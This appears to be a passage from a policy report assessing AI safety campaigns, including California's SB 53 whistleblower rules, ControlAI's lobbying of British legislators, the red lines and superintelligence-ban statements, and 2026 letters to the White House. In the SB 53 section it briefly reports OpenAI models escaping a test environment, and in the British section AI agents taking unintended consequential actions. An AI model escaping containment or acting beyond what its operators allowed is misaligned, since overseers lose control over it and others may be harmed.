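The choice of Li may also have helped the second bill. She had opposed SB 1047, so that bill's critics could hardly dismiss the group she helped lead as doomsayers. The group still recommended incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protections. It argued that some conduct may clearly pose a risk without breaking any existing law. Hilton and colleagues had said much the same a year earlier.

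### What became of the four demands

SB 53 is a binding rule, the highest of the five levels, and it partly meets two of the four demands in the Right to Warn letter. Developers may not use contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers, and may not punish them for doing so. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and normally show the reports to directors every quarter.

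The other two demands concerned speaking to the public. Legislators in effect accepted that employees should be able to warn the government, but SB 53 creates no right to speak to the public and doesn't require a channel to an independent organisation.

The protection is also narrow, covering only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) attributes this limit to late amendments. An engineer with other duties who notices the same danger must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. Most staff therefore still face the gap that the thirteen signers complained about.

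Even safety staff must meet a high threshold. Unless they are reporting a violation of SB 53 itself, they need reasonable cause to believe that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protections, point to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. An employee who had foreseen this might have struggled to show that it could cause that much harm. Nobody outside the government can yet tell how often employees use the law, because the attorney general's annual summaries of their reports do not begin until 2027.

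Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of casualties. It would also stop companies from using employment contracts to force disputes over retaliation into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

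Sayidali and colleagues begin their case for the bill with Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter, but they don't show that Grassley got the idea from the letter. The bill's key phrase, "substantial and specific", came from elsewhere, since federal law has used that standard to protect government employees for decades. As of 20 August 2026, Congress had passed neither the bill nor the amendment.

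## Getting lawmakers themselves to sign: the ControlAI campaign in Britain

Most of the people who signed letters about SB 1047 had no vote on it. In Britain, ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for governments to prohibit superintelligence, asked legislators themselves to sign a short statement about regulating the most powerful AI systems. It began approaching them in late 2024 and had 125 signatures by May 2026.

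Lawmakers who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction a global priority, echoing the 2023 extinction statement. They say that specialised AI boosts growth and public services, but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They conclude that Britain can have the benefits and limit the risks if it keeps its "promise to introduce binding regulation" of the most powerful systems.

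Labour made the promise in its 2024 manifesto, which committed the party to binding regulation of the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models (quoted in the Christian charity CARE's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Labour then won the election, and its promise made the statement unusually easy to sign. Labour MPs could sign without contradicting their party, and opposition MPs could sign to embarrass it. Neither group had to believe that AI might cause extinction, because the statement's first sentence only reports what other people have said. It is easy to check whether the government has introduced a bill, but a very mild one would satisfy the demand.

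### From briefing to signature

The fullest account of the campaign is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a forum post by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this, but most of their figures come from ControlAI.

ControlAI's staff write to politicians they have no connection with. Those who accept get a private briefing on extinction risk, and the staff then ask them to sign. After that, the staff encourage signers to speak publicly and act in Parliament. About three people did this work in Britain.

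One of them, García Martínez (2025), reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that more than 70 politicians were briefed between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest came from the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Eight further meetings involved only parliamentary staff.

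By 5 May 2026 ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. About 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign before their meeting went on to sign. That rate is high, but it leaves out politicians who declined a meeting, who were probably less sympathetic. Applied to 160 meetings, it yields only about 78 signatures, so several dozen of the 125 signatories presumably signed by email or before their meeting.

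Emails from the public produced far fewer signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza credits them with five to ten signatures.

The number of signers passed 100 in December 2025, when California Insider covered it in *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. Of the 125 signers in May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. At the end of July, Ahmed's *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026) still gave the total as "more than 125", so growth had apparently slowed.

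ControlAI publishes the names of the roughly 120 signatories, so outsiders can check them. They range from John McDonnell on Labour's left to the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, and include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. ControlAI is the only source for the number of meetings and the success rate.

### Fast compared with what?

lgonza compared the campaign with eight others in Britain and concluded that it was among the fastest at recruiting parliamentarians. The closest match is Zero Hour, a small group that has sought support for a climate and nature bill since 2020. It has 246 parliamentary supporters, or about 45 a year. ControlAI's 125 in sixteen months looks twice as fast, but the comparison changes if one separates the two houses and leaves out the devolved legislatures:

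| | ControlAI | Zero Hour |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | 16 months | about 5.5 years |
| MPs | about 46 | 192 |
| Members of the Lords | about 46 | 54 |
| MPs per year | about 35 | about 35 |
| Members of the Lords per year | about 35 | about 10 |

ControlAI and Zero Hour recruited MPs at the same average rate. ControlAI's lead at Westminster came entirely from the Lords, whose members never face an election. Its rate among MPs is still respectable, because Parliament had accepted the case for climate action long before Zero Hour started, whereas few MPs in 2024 had thought about superintelligence.

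The Big Ask, a campaign for a climate law that Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, is a more important comparison for policy. It got 412 MPs, 64% of the Commons, to sign a parliamentary motion. The government announced a climate bill eighteen months after the launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. lgonza correctly points out that signing such a motion is a weak commitment. But most MPs signed, and about 200,000 people wrote to them. ControlAI's commitments are firmer, but they come from about 7% of MPs and have little public pressure behind them.

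### What the signers did next

Some signers also raised the issue in the House of Lords. Lord Fairfax of Cameron secured a debate in January 2026 and urged ministers to protect humanity from the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). He feared they might have only about five years to do so. Later that month, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the government how it planned to regulate superintelligent AI. Three days later he led a debate on an international moratorium, in which he thanked ControlAI (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

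These debates are the best evidence that the campaign had an effect. ControlAI briefed politicians, some of them signed, and signers then used parliamentary time to discuss AI safety and credited the group. But Parliament would have discussed AI safety anyway. The MP who opened a Commons debate on it in December 2025 thanked helpers from PauseAI, a different group, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025).

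In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted it with ControlAI's help, and eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. The amendment, printed in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would have let ministers take powers to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, when an AI system had helped to cause a security failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Ministers would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI". The amendment was among those before the Commons on 16 June. MPs evidently didn't add it to the bill, because Sobel later urged the Lords to take it up.

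Sobel's next attempt was more ambitious. On 8 September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had written. UK Parliament (2026) listed it as a Ten Minute Rule Motion, a procedure that gives an MP ten minutes to argue for a new bill. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes its main provisions:

- Nobody could develop superintelligent AI in Britain, and anyone who did could face a large fine or prison.
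- The authorities would monitor and restrict work that might lead to it.
- The government would have to seek an international agreement banning it everywhere.

Pinsent Masons notes that bills of this kind rarely become law without government support. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill might not deliver an international agreement but would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

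The bill also went much further than the statement, which calls for regulation but does not mention a ban. Some signers do want a ban. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), written by one of them, argues for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal. Baroness Berger, who speaks for the campaign in the Lords, instead told Ahmed that she wanted the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a security threat and set guardrails, but also to invest seriously in British AI, because the country was "being left behind". As with the pause letter, a minister could not safely infer from the signatures which policies the signers would support.

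### The AI bill that never came

As of 7 December 2026 the government had not introduced the law that Labour promised. Its explanations changed over time.

At first ministers said they needed to know more. In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" and that the AI Security Institute was building an evidence base (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The next month Baroness Lloyd told Lord Hunt that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The signer who wrote for LabourList blamed "competing priorities". When an MP asked in May 2026 where the AI bill was, the minister replied that the government had delivered 75% of its plan for AI and growth (Westminster Brief, *Artificial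 Intelligence*).

Andy Burnham became prime minister over the summer and gave Narayan, now minister for AI, a place at cabinet meetings. On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended, in incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute (*Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan, 2026). These incidents made it harder for the government to claim it lacked evidence, but the next day it refused to back Sobel's bill. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government said a ban was not the "right approach", though it was exploring narrower measures on national security. A month later, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks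 they should address.

On 30 November Burnham used much stronger language, warning in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He set up a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wanted the G20 countries to agree on four guardrails, one of which was that independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing the risks.

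Six days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, ruled out making such checks compulsory in Britain. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*, reports his reasons: Britain might lose access to the most advanced models if it passed a law, no country could pass one alone, and much of the race was between the United States and China. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator.

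The worry about access is reasonable but looks overstated. California has passed a law on frontier models, and the European Union has passed a wider one. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe, but he took it back within two days. Britain is a smaller market than either, so companies could more easily do without it, and the institute depends on their cooperation. Still, Labour promised binding rules in 2024 knowing that the leading developers were mostly American.

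On the five levels, Burnham's committee counts as a place on the agenda and his G20 pledge counts as a commitment, though only to hold talks. Little of this can be credited to the signatures. Burnham cited conversations with the AI Security Institute and the heads of AI laboratories. He also spoke shortly after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and said its speed and nature suggested AI tools had enabled it. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and given it a draft bill, but this doesn't show that the campaign influenced what Burnham did.

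The companies had far more access to ministers than ControlAI did. In official disclosures from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters, compared with about one for ControlAI. In the technology department, industry had nearly nine meetings for every one held by anybody else. lgonza acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, since ControlAI concentrated on ordinary members of Parliament. But ministers decide whether there will be a government bill, and a longer list of signers would not have answered Reynolds's reason for not having one, which concerned the companies' products.

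### Does a signature cost a lawmaker anything?

Elite performativity is a more serious charge against a legislator than against a professor, because a legislator can do more than sign. Most of these signers risked little. Members of the Lords do not face election. The 32 devolved legislators, a quarter of the total, could not vote on a bill at Westminster whatever they signed. A serving minister would have risked the most, since ministers have to defend government policy in public, but Camrose signed after leaving office. For MPs outside the government, the main risk was looking foolish, and that risk shrank as more respectable people signed.

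Fairfax, Hunt and Sobel followed up their signatures with action, so they plainly did not sign just for show. The other signatories are harder to judge. Sobel's amendment had twelve names on it, including his own, so even if every co-sponsor had signed the statement, only about a quarter of the MPs who signed the statement backed the amendment. Some of the others may have disliked this particular power or never been asked to support it. Nobody has had to vote on what the statement requests, because the government has not put a bill before them.

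The speeches don't prove that signing made anyone more active, either. A peer who already worried about superintelligence would be more likely to accept a briefing, sign and then ask for a debate. Or the briefing might have led peers both to sign and to speak, which would be a success for ControlAI's method but not for the statement.

Political scientists have avoided this problem in American state legislatures by choosing at random which members a campaign contacts. In a 2009 study, Daniel Bergan did this with an email campaign for a smoke-free workplace law in New Hampshire and found that the emails substantially affected how legislators voted. Bergan and Richard Cole later tested phone calls from constituents to Michigan legislators about a bill on school bullying. The calls made a legislator about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. But Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer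 found no effect in four lobbying experiments in two state legislatures.

These results are only mildly encouraging for ControlAI. In the experiments that worked, campaigners contacted legislators about a bill coming to a vote, whereas ControlAI's statement concerned a bill that did not exist. British party managers also tell MPs how to vote and can punish those who refuse, so contact from a campaign would probably change fewer votes at Westminster than in New Hampshire.

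ControlAI could have run a similar experiment. It had only three people to brief 650 MPs, so it had to approach some long before others. If it had chosen the order at random, it could have compared what the early and late groups went on to say and do in Parliament.

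## The 2025 calls for red lines and for a ban on superintelligence

Reynolds said that no country could pass an AI law alone. A year earlier, campaigners had tried to avoid that problem by addressing every government at once. In September 2025, one group called for an international agreement on things AI must never do. In October, another called for a ban on building superintelligence until scientists and the public were satisfied.

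### Red lines by the end of 2026

Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, announced the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. It urges governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign.

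More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. Unusually, the signers include AI developers in both the United States and China, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief information security officer, and the Chinese company Z.ai. Most of the politicians had left office, but Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, and Scott Wiener, the author of California's bills, were still legislators.

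The organisers define a red line as a prohibition that holds under any circumstances. Some would limit what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, and others would limit what AI systems can do, such as copying themselves without human permission. The organisers give ten examples but don't endorse any of them, because they want scientists and diplomats to settle the definitions. Anyone can check whether governments met the deadline, though a treaty covering only the least controversial red line might technically meet it.

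The organisers also suggested steps for governments to take during 2026:

- In February, governments at the AI Impact Summit in India could endorse some initial red lines.
- In July, the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, could set out clear and verifiable red lines in its outcome document.
- By the end of the year, the General Assembly could invite negotiations, or a group of willing ministers could launch them.

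Even the last step would only start negotiations on a treaty, but the call asks for a working agreement by the same date. The organisers seem to have known that their main demand could not be met.

### What governments had agreed by December

As of early December 2026, governments have not reached such an agreement. More than 27 heads of state and government signed a call in the week of 24 September for AI to remain under human control. That call probably did not start negotiations, because on 24 September the organisers and their allies were still urging governments, in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), to "open negotiations".

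The earlier steps don't seem to have gone much better. The organisers' own account mentions a workshop in Delhi during the February summit, but no endorsement of red lines by the governments there. At the July meeting the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for worldwide controls on AI, according to Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026). In September he was still asking countries to work towards a framework for managing the risks.

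Some international limits on AI exist, but they predate the campaign. The Council of Europe opened a binding convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The organisers reasonably cite all three as precedents, but their call did not bring them about.

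Since the launch, the organisers have held six workshops in five countries and spoken with diplomats from more than twenty. Researchers on environmental treaties warn against mistaking such activity and access for influence. The organisers also list world leaders who have voiced support for binding international guardrails, including Pope Francis, who died five months before the campaign began and so could not have been responding to it.

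The nearest thing to official adoption was a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, in which Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) adds that he wanted independent verification, as the campaign does. This resembles the second level of effect, changed wording, but Türk speaks for a UN office and cannot commit any government. His use of the phrase "red lines" is also weak evidence that he took the idea from the campaign, since Chinese and Western scientists had used it in a joint statement in 2024.

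The United States was the most important opponent. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). In the same debate Emmanuel Macron, whose country chaired the G7 that year, wanted governments to be able to audit AI models, but he also wanted every region to develop its own models. A government can hold both views, but the second gives it a reason to keep its own developers free of strict limits.

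In response to this sort of obstacle, the organisers say that middle powers have made binding treaties before without the largest military powers, citing the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. The second example is less encouraging because no country with nuclear weapons has joined. An agreement on AI without the United States could restrict what American companies sell in the countries that signed it, but not what they build at home.

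### Eleven years on autonomous weapons

One of the campaign's ten examples is a ban on weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, which is close to what AI and robotics researchers requested in a 2015 open letter. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, published it. The researchers wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, which left room for some defensive systems. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, had been asking for a ban since April 2013.

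Governments have mostly discussed the idea under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose five protocols each cover a type of weapon. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. It has produced no new weapons law in thirty years, according to the Guardian, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026).

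Besides collecting signatures, the Future of Life Institute cosponsored a forum in New York in September 2026 with six governments, the UN's human rights office, the Red Cross and others. Ministers there called for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin at the convention's review conference in Geneva that November, according to the institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported a binding instrument, by the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

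Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows what happened to the proposal, which began as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028:

- *Thursday evening.* The draft now offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate".
- *Friday afternoon.* Delegates saw a new version about a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand.
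- *Saturday, about 2:00.* The text still said "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions, but it no longer promised a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to both.
- *By 3:30.* "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The conference ended with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" that may have no legal force. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called it an "empty agreement".

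Løvold clearly wanted a treaty, and in his headline he blames both the United States and Russia. By his account, the United States helped weaken the text during the week, but Russia raised the final objections. On the five-level scale, the issue has been on the agenda for years, and the November decision is at best a weak commitment to keep drafting.

The 2015 letter is a discouraging precedent for the red lines campaign. Its supporters had a narrower demand, an existing treaty to work under and, eventually, the backing of about a hundred governments, but after eleven years they still could not get negotiations started. The red lines campaign allowed fifteen months for a broader agreement. More signatures or support from other governments would not have helped in Geneva, because the states that mattered most were refusing to negotiate.

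Other red lines might be easier to agree on than one against autonomous weapons, which armies want. No government, for example, wants an AI system that copies itself to escape the government's control. The organisers argue that even rivals share an interest in preventing disasters that cross borders. The American and Chinese understanding on nuclear weapons lends this some support, but it required the two countries to give up very little, since neither was planning to let AI launch its missiles.

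### A prohibition in thirty words

The Future of Life Institute published its thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, a month after the red lines call. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is also "strong public buy-in".

It is hard to say exactly what this would prohibit. The preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The Institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), says "most cognitive tasks", a lower threshold that AI could reach years earlier. No one can be sure before training a model whether it will reach either threshold, so a regulator would need a proxy, such as the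 amount of computation. The statement doesn't suggest one.

"Development" is also ambiguous. Several leading companies say openly that they intend to build superintelligence. If development includes working toward that goal, they would have to change their plans at once. If it means only producing a system that meets the definition, nobody would break the rule until such a system existed, when it would be too late for the rule to help.

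The statement does not specify who would judge whether its conditions for lifting the prohibition, scientific consensus and public buy-in, had been met. Scientific consensus could mean that national academies agree or that no prominent scientists dissent, and under the second reading a few scientists could keep the ban in place indefinitely. Public buy-in could mean a poll, a referendum or a vote in a legislature. It is also unclear which public must agree, since the technology would affect every country but the Institute polled only Americans.

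The statement has one advantage over the pause letter, whose six-month deadline made its failure obvious. The 2025 prohibition would have no end date, and anyone who wanted to build superintelligence would have to show that it was safe and wanted. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* noted that neither condition held at the time.

Signers described the demand differently. In the launch release, Tegmark said that experts wanted to "ban" superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a call to require adequate safety measures. Tegmark's description is closer to the words people signed, but Russell's makes the statement easier to defend because governments already require proof of safety for medicines and aircraft.

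### From Steve Bannon to Susan Rice

The list of signers was the most newsworthy part. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) opened with Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Transformer headlined its report *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 extinction statement, called the signers the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety in its *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

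The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement, but the Institute does not name any of them among the executives who signed this one. Their companies would have been the main targets of a ban. Their absence makes the statement harder to dismiss as industry hype, but it also means the statement lacks the signatures that had impressed Sunak. The new signers instead offered governments political cover, since a Republican who feared looking like a Democrat on AI could point to Bannon, and a Democrat could point to Rice.

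There is little sign that this political cover helped persuade Trump, whom Bannon had once advised. At the UN eleven months later, Trump said of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." Many of the other political signers, including Rice, Mullen and seven former members of Congress, had left office and could not vote on legislation.

On the first day, Gizmodo counted more than 1,300 signatures and the Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000. The conservative group Turning Point USA soon put the total above 29,000. By the end of the month it was almost 65,000, according to the Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, whose headline rounds up. That is about twice as many as the pause letter collected in more than three years. The statement's page lists an undated count of 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

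These totals are a better measure of how many people the Institute could reach than of pressure on governments. Signing online takes a minute, and 70,000 people spread around the world would not worry many politicians.

### What the poll measured

The Institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement, perhaps because the statement made public opinion one of its conditions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that 64% wanted work on superhuman AI to stop, either permanently or until someone proved it safe. According to the Institute's release, 73% wanted robust regulation and 5% supported the existing unregulated development.

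Tegmark then announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted 5 from 100, which counts everyone who was undecided as an opponent of the race. The 64% figure is a better guide to support for the demand.

In a second poll, which the Future of Life Institute ran in February 2026, 69% of 1,004 likely voters favoured prohibiting superintelligence until the two conditions were met, and 9% were against. Voters rated their agreement with a principle and saw no opposing argument. When Elsey and Moss asked about a pause in 2023, they included an opposing view and found 51% support. The policies differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but wording probably accounts for some of the gap.

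Even so, it would be hard to turn 69% support for the prohibition into majority opposition by changing the question. A more serious concern is that voters may not care enough to act on their answers, since existential risk did poorly as a call to action in the survey by Trippenbach and colleagues.

### Could anyone enforce it?

Some critics thought a ban on superintelligence was silly. Alvy (2025), in *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»*, a post on a Spanish technology blog, compared it to prohibiting rain in Galicia, a famously wet part of Spain. Although technology often seems to arrive like weather, frontier AI developers must raise billions of dollars and build data centres, which gives governments something to inspect.

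A stronger version of the objection is that inspection would have to cover every country able to train such a system. Governments would have to either trust each other to an unusual degree or rely on an international body with access to the world's largest computing facilities. The United States and China would both have to accept that body, and people who worry about a few companies having too much power might have the same worry about the inspectors. The statement doesn't address this objection because it doesn't describe enforcement.

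Defenders of the superintelligence statement could reply that it was not meant to be a draft treaty. The preamble gives the aim as creating "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety used the same phrase about its own statement in 2023. This is a fair defence of a short text, but it is less convincing when the text contains a demand, because an official who asks what to do next needs the details worked out.

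In Britain, ControlAI worked out some of the details in a bill that Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, which matches the statement's central demand quite closely. But ControlAI had been briefing parliamentarians for about a year when the statement came out. The statement may have made such a bill sound less eccentric, though ControlAI's own campaign is enough to explain the bill.

World leaders at the UN that month preferred milder language. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026), the Future of Life Institute's chief executive, welcomed their calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but wanted practical solutions. Pacing would only slow the race, which the statement would stop.

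### From famous names to unions and churches

In January 2026, three months after the statement, the Future of Life Institute brought a coalition together in New Orleans. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the Institute launched on 4 March. The declaration has 33 principles under five headings, which range from keeping humans in charge to making AI companies accountable.

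One principle repeats the October 2025 demand but changes "will be done" to "can be done", so that superintelligence should remain prohibited until scientists agree that it can be done safely. The new condition is easier to meet, since a safe method could exist without every company using it. Another principle, which overlaps with much of the red lines call, is that nobody should design AI systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction.

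Most of the other principles concern more familiar problems. They would require labels on AI-generated content, safety tests for chatbots and criminal penalties for executives whose prohibited products target children. The word "extinction", which was in the preamble of the October statement, does not appear. This fits the advice of Trippenbach and colleagues to campaign on everyday harms, though the Institute may have reached the same conclusion on its own.

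The choice of signers changed more than the text did. The launch release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation and the Congress of Christian Leaders. It also names the Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen. (The full list of organisations is less impressive. It has duplicates and includes a photographer's business and a travel website.)

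Unions and churches have an organized membership, which the scientists and actors who backed SB 1047 lacked. A teachers' union, for example, has members in every district and can support or oppose a candidate. In February the Institute also began advertising directly to voters, with a campaign costing up to $8 million in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which had a Senate election that November. The campaign was aimed at American politicians who needed votes, whereas the red lines call had been aimed at diplomats.

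The broader platform also attracted at least one former critic. Meredith Whittaker, who complained in 2023 that predictions of doom overshadowed present harms, endorsed a declaration that covers both corporate abuses and superintelligence. This helps campaigners, because officials had been able to cite the dispute between the two camps as a reason to wait.

A platform this wide is also easier for governments to satisfy in part. Signers agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, and the Project Liberty Institute noted that some of the liability provisions needed more work. A legislator could pass a law on labelling chatbots and claim to have answered the coalition without mentioning superintelligence, and the teachers' union might be content with that even if the Future of Life Institute was not.

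In an early example from Florida, the Future of Life Institute announced five days after the launch that Governor Ron DeSantis had directed state agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. This directive is a commitment, the fourth of the five levels, which neither of the 2025 demands had reached with any American official named here. But five days is too short for the declaration to have caused it, and it doesn't concern a ban on superintelligence.

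The Institute's polling for the declaration shows why politicians might like the package. Asked to choose between two approaches to AI, 80% of voters preferred the one in which humans stay in charge and 10% preferred fast development with few rules. The first option was chosen by 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters. It also promised to protect children, relationships and privacy and to hold companies accountable, which probably increased its support.

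By September 2026 the people behind both 2025 texts were focusing on a narrower danger, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), the Institute's response to the heads of government, called for companies to limit it immediately. The Institute also signed the AI Safety Connect statement, which asked governments to set a common limit on it, with independent checks, until companies could do it safely.

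This demand has a practical advantage over a ban on superintelligence because it concerns what companies do, rather than what they might one day produce. Auditors could examine how much of a laboratory's research its AI systems carry out, if someone had the authority to give them access. Governments would still have to agree on where to set the limit, which the statement's signers left to negotiations that had not yet started.

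## The 2026 letters to the White House

Most of the leading frontier AI companies are American, so the US government is best placed to slow them. Three groups wrote to the White House between May and July 2026. Their letters are worth comparing because all three went to the same president and advisers, and differed mainly in who signed them and what they asked for.

| | Trump's allies | Companies | AI company employees |
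|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 15 May | 24 July | 28 July |
| Signers | More than 60 people | 235 companies | 1,134 people at launch, 1,324 by early August |
| Demand | Compulsory testing and government approval of powerful models | No restrictions on open-weight models | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing |
| What the White House was already doing | Drafting an order on reviewing models | Defending open-weight models in public | Running a voluntary review of new models |

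### Sixty allies and an order already in draft

Humans First, a conservative group, sent its letter to Donald Trump on Friday 15 May, and the press had reported it by Monday. The signers included Steve Bannon, who had also signed the 2025 superintelligence statement, and about three dozen church leaders, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* noted that one signer worked for the Future of Life Institute.

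They compared frontier AI to nuclear materials and aircraft, and wanted "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of dangerous models before release. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) also quotes them as writing that "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves". Whether Trump met the demand for government approval is easy to check, because a company either needs the government's permission to release a model or doesn't.

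The White House had been discussing the question for weeks. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* credits this with jolting the administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026) reports that by 4 May officials were considering an executive order that would set up a government review of new models, and that they had described their plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before.

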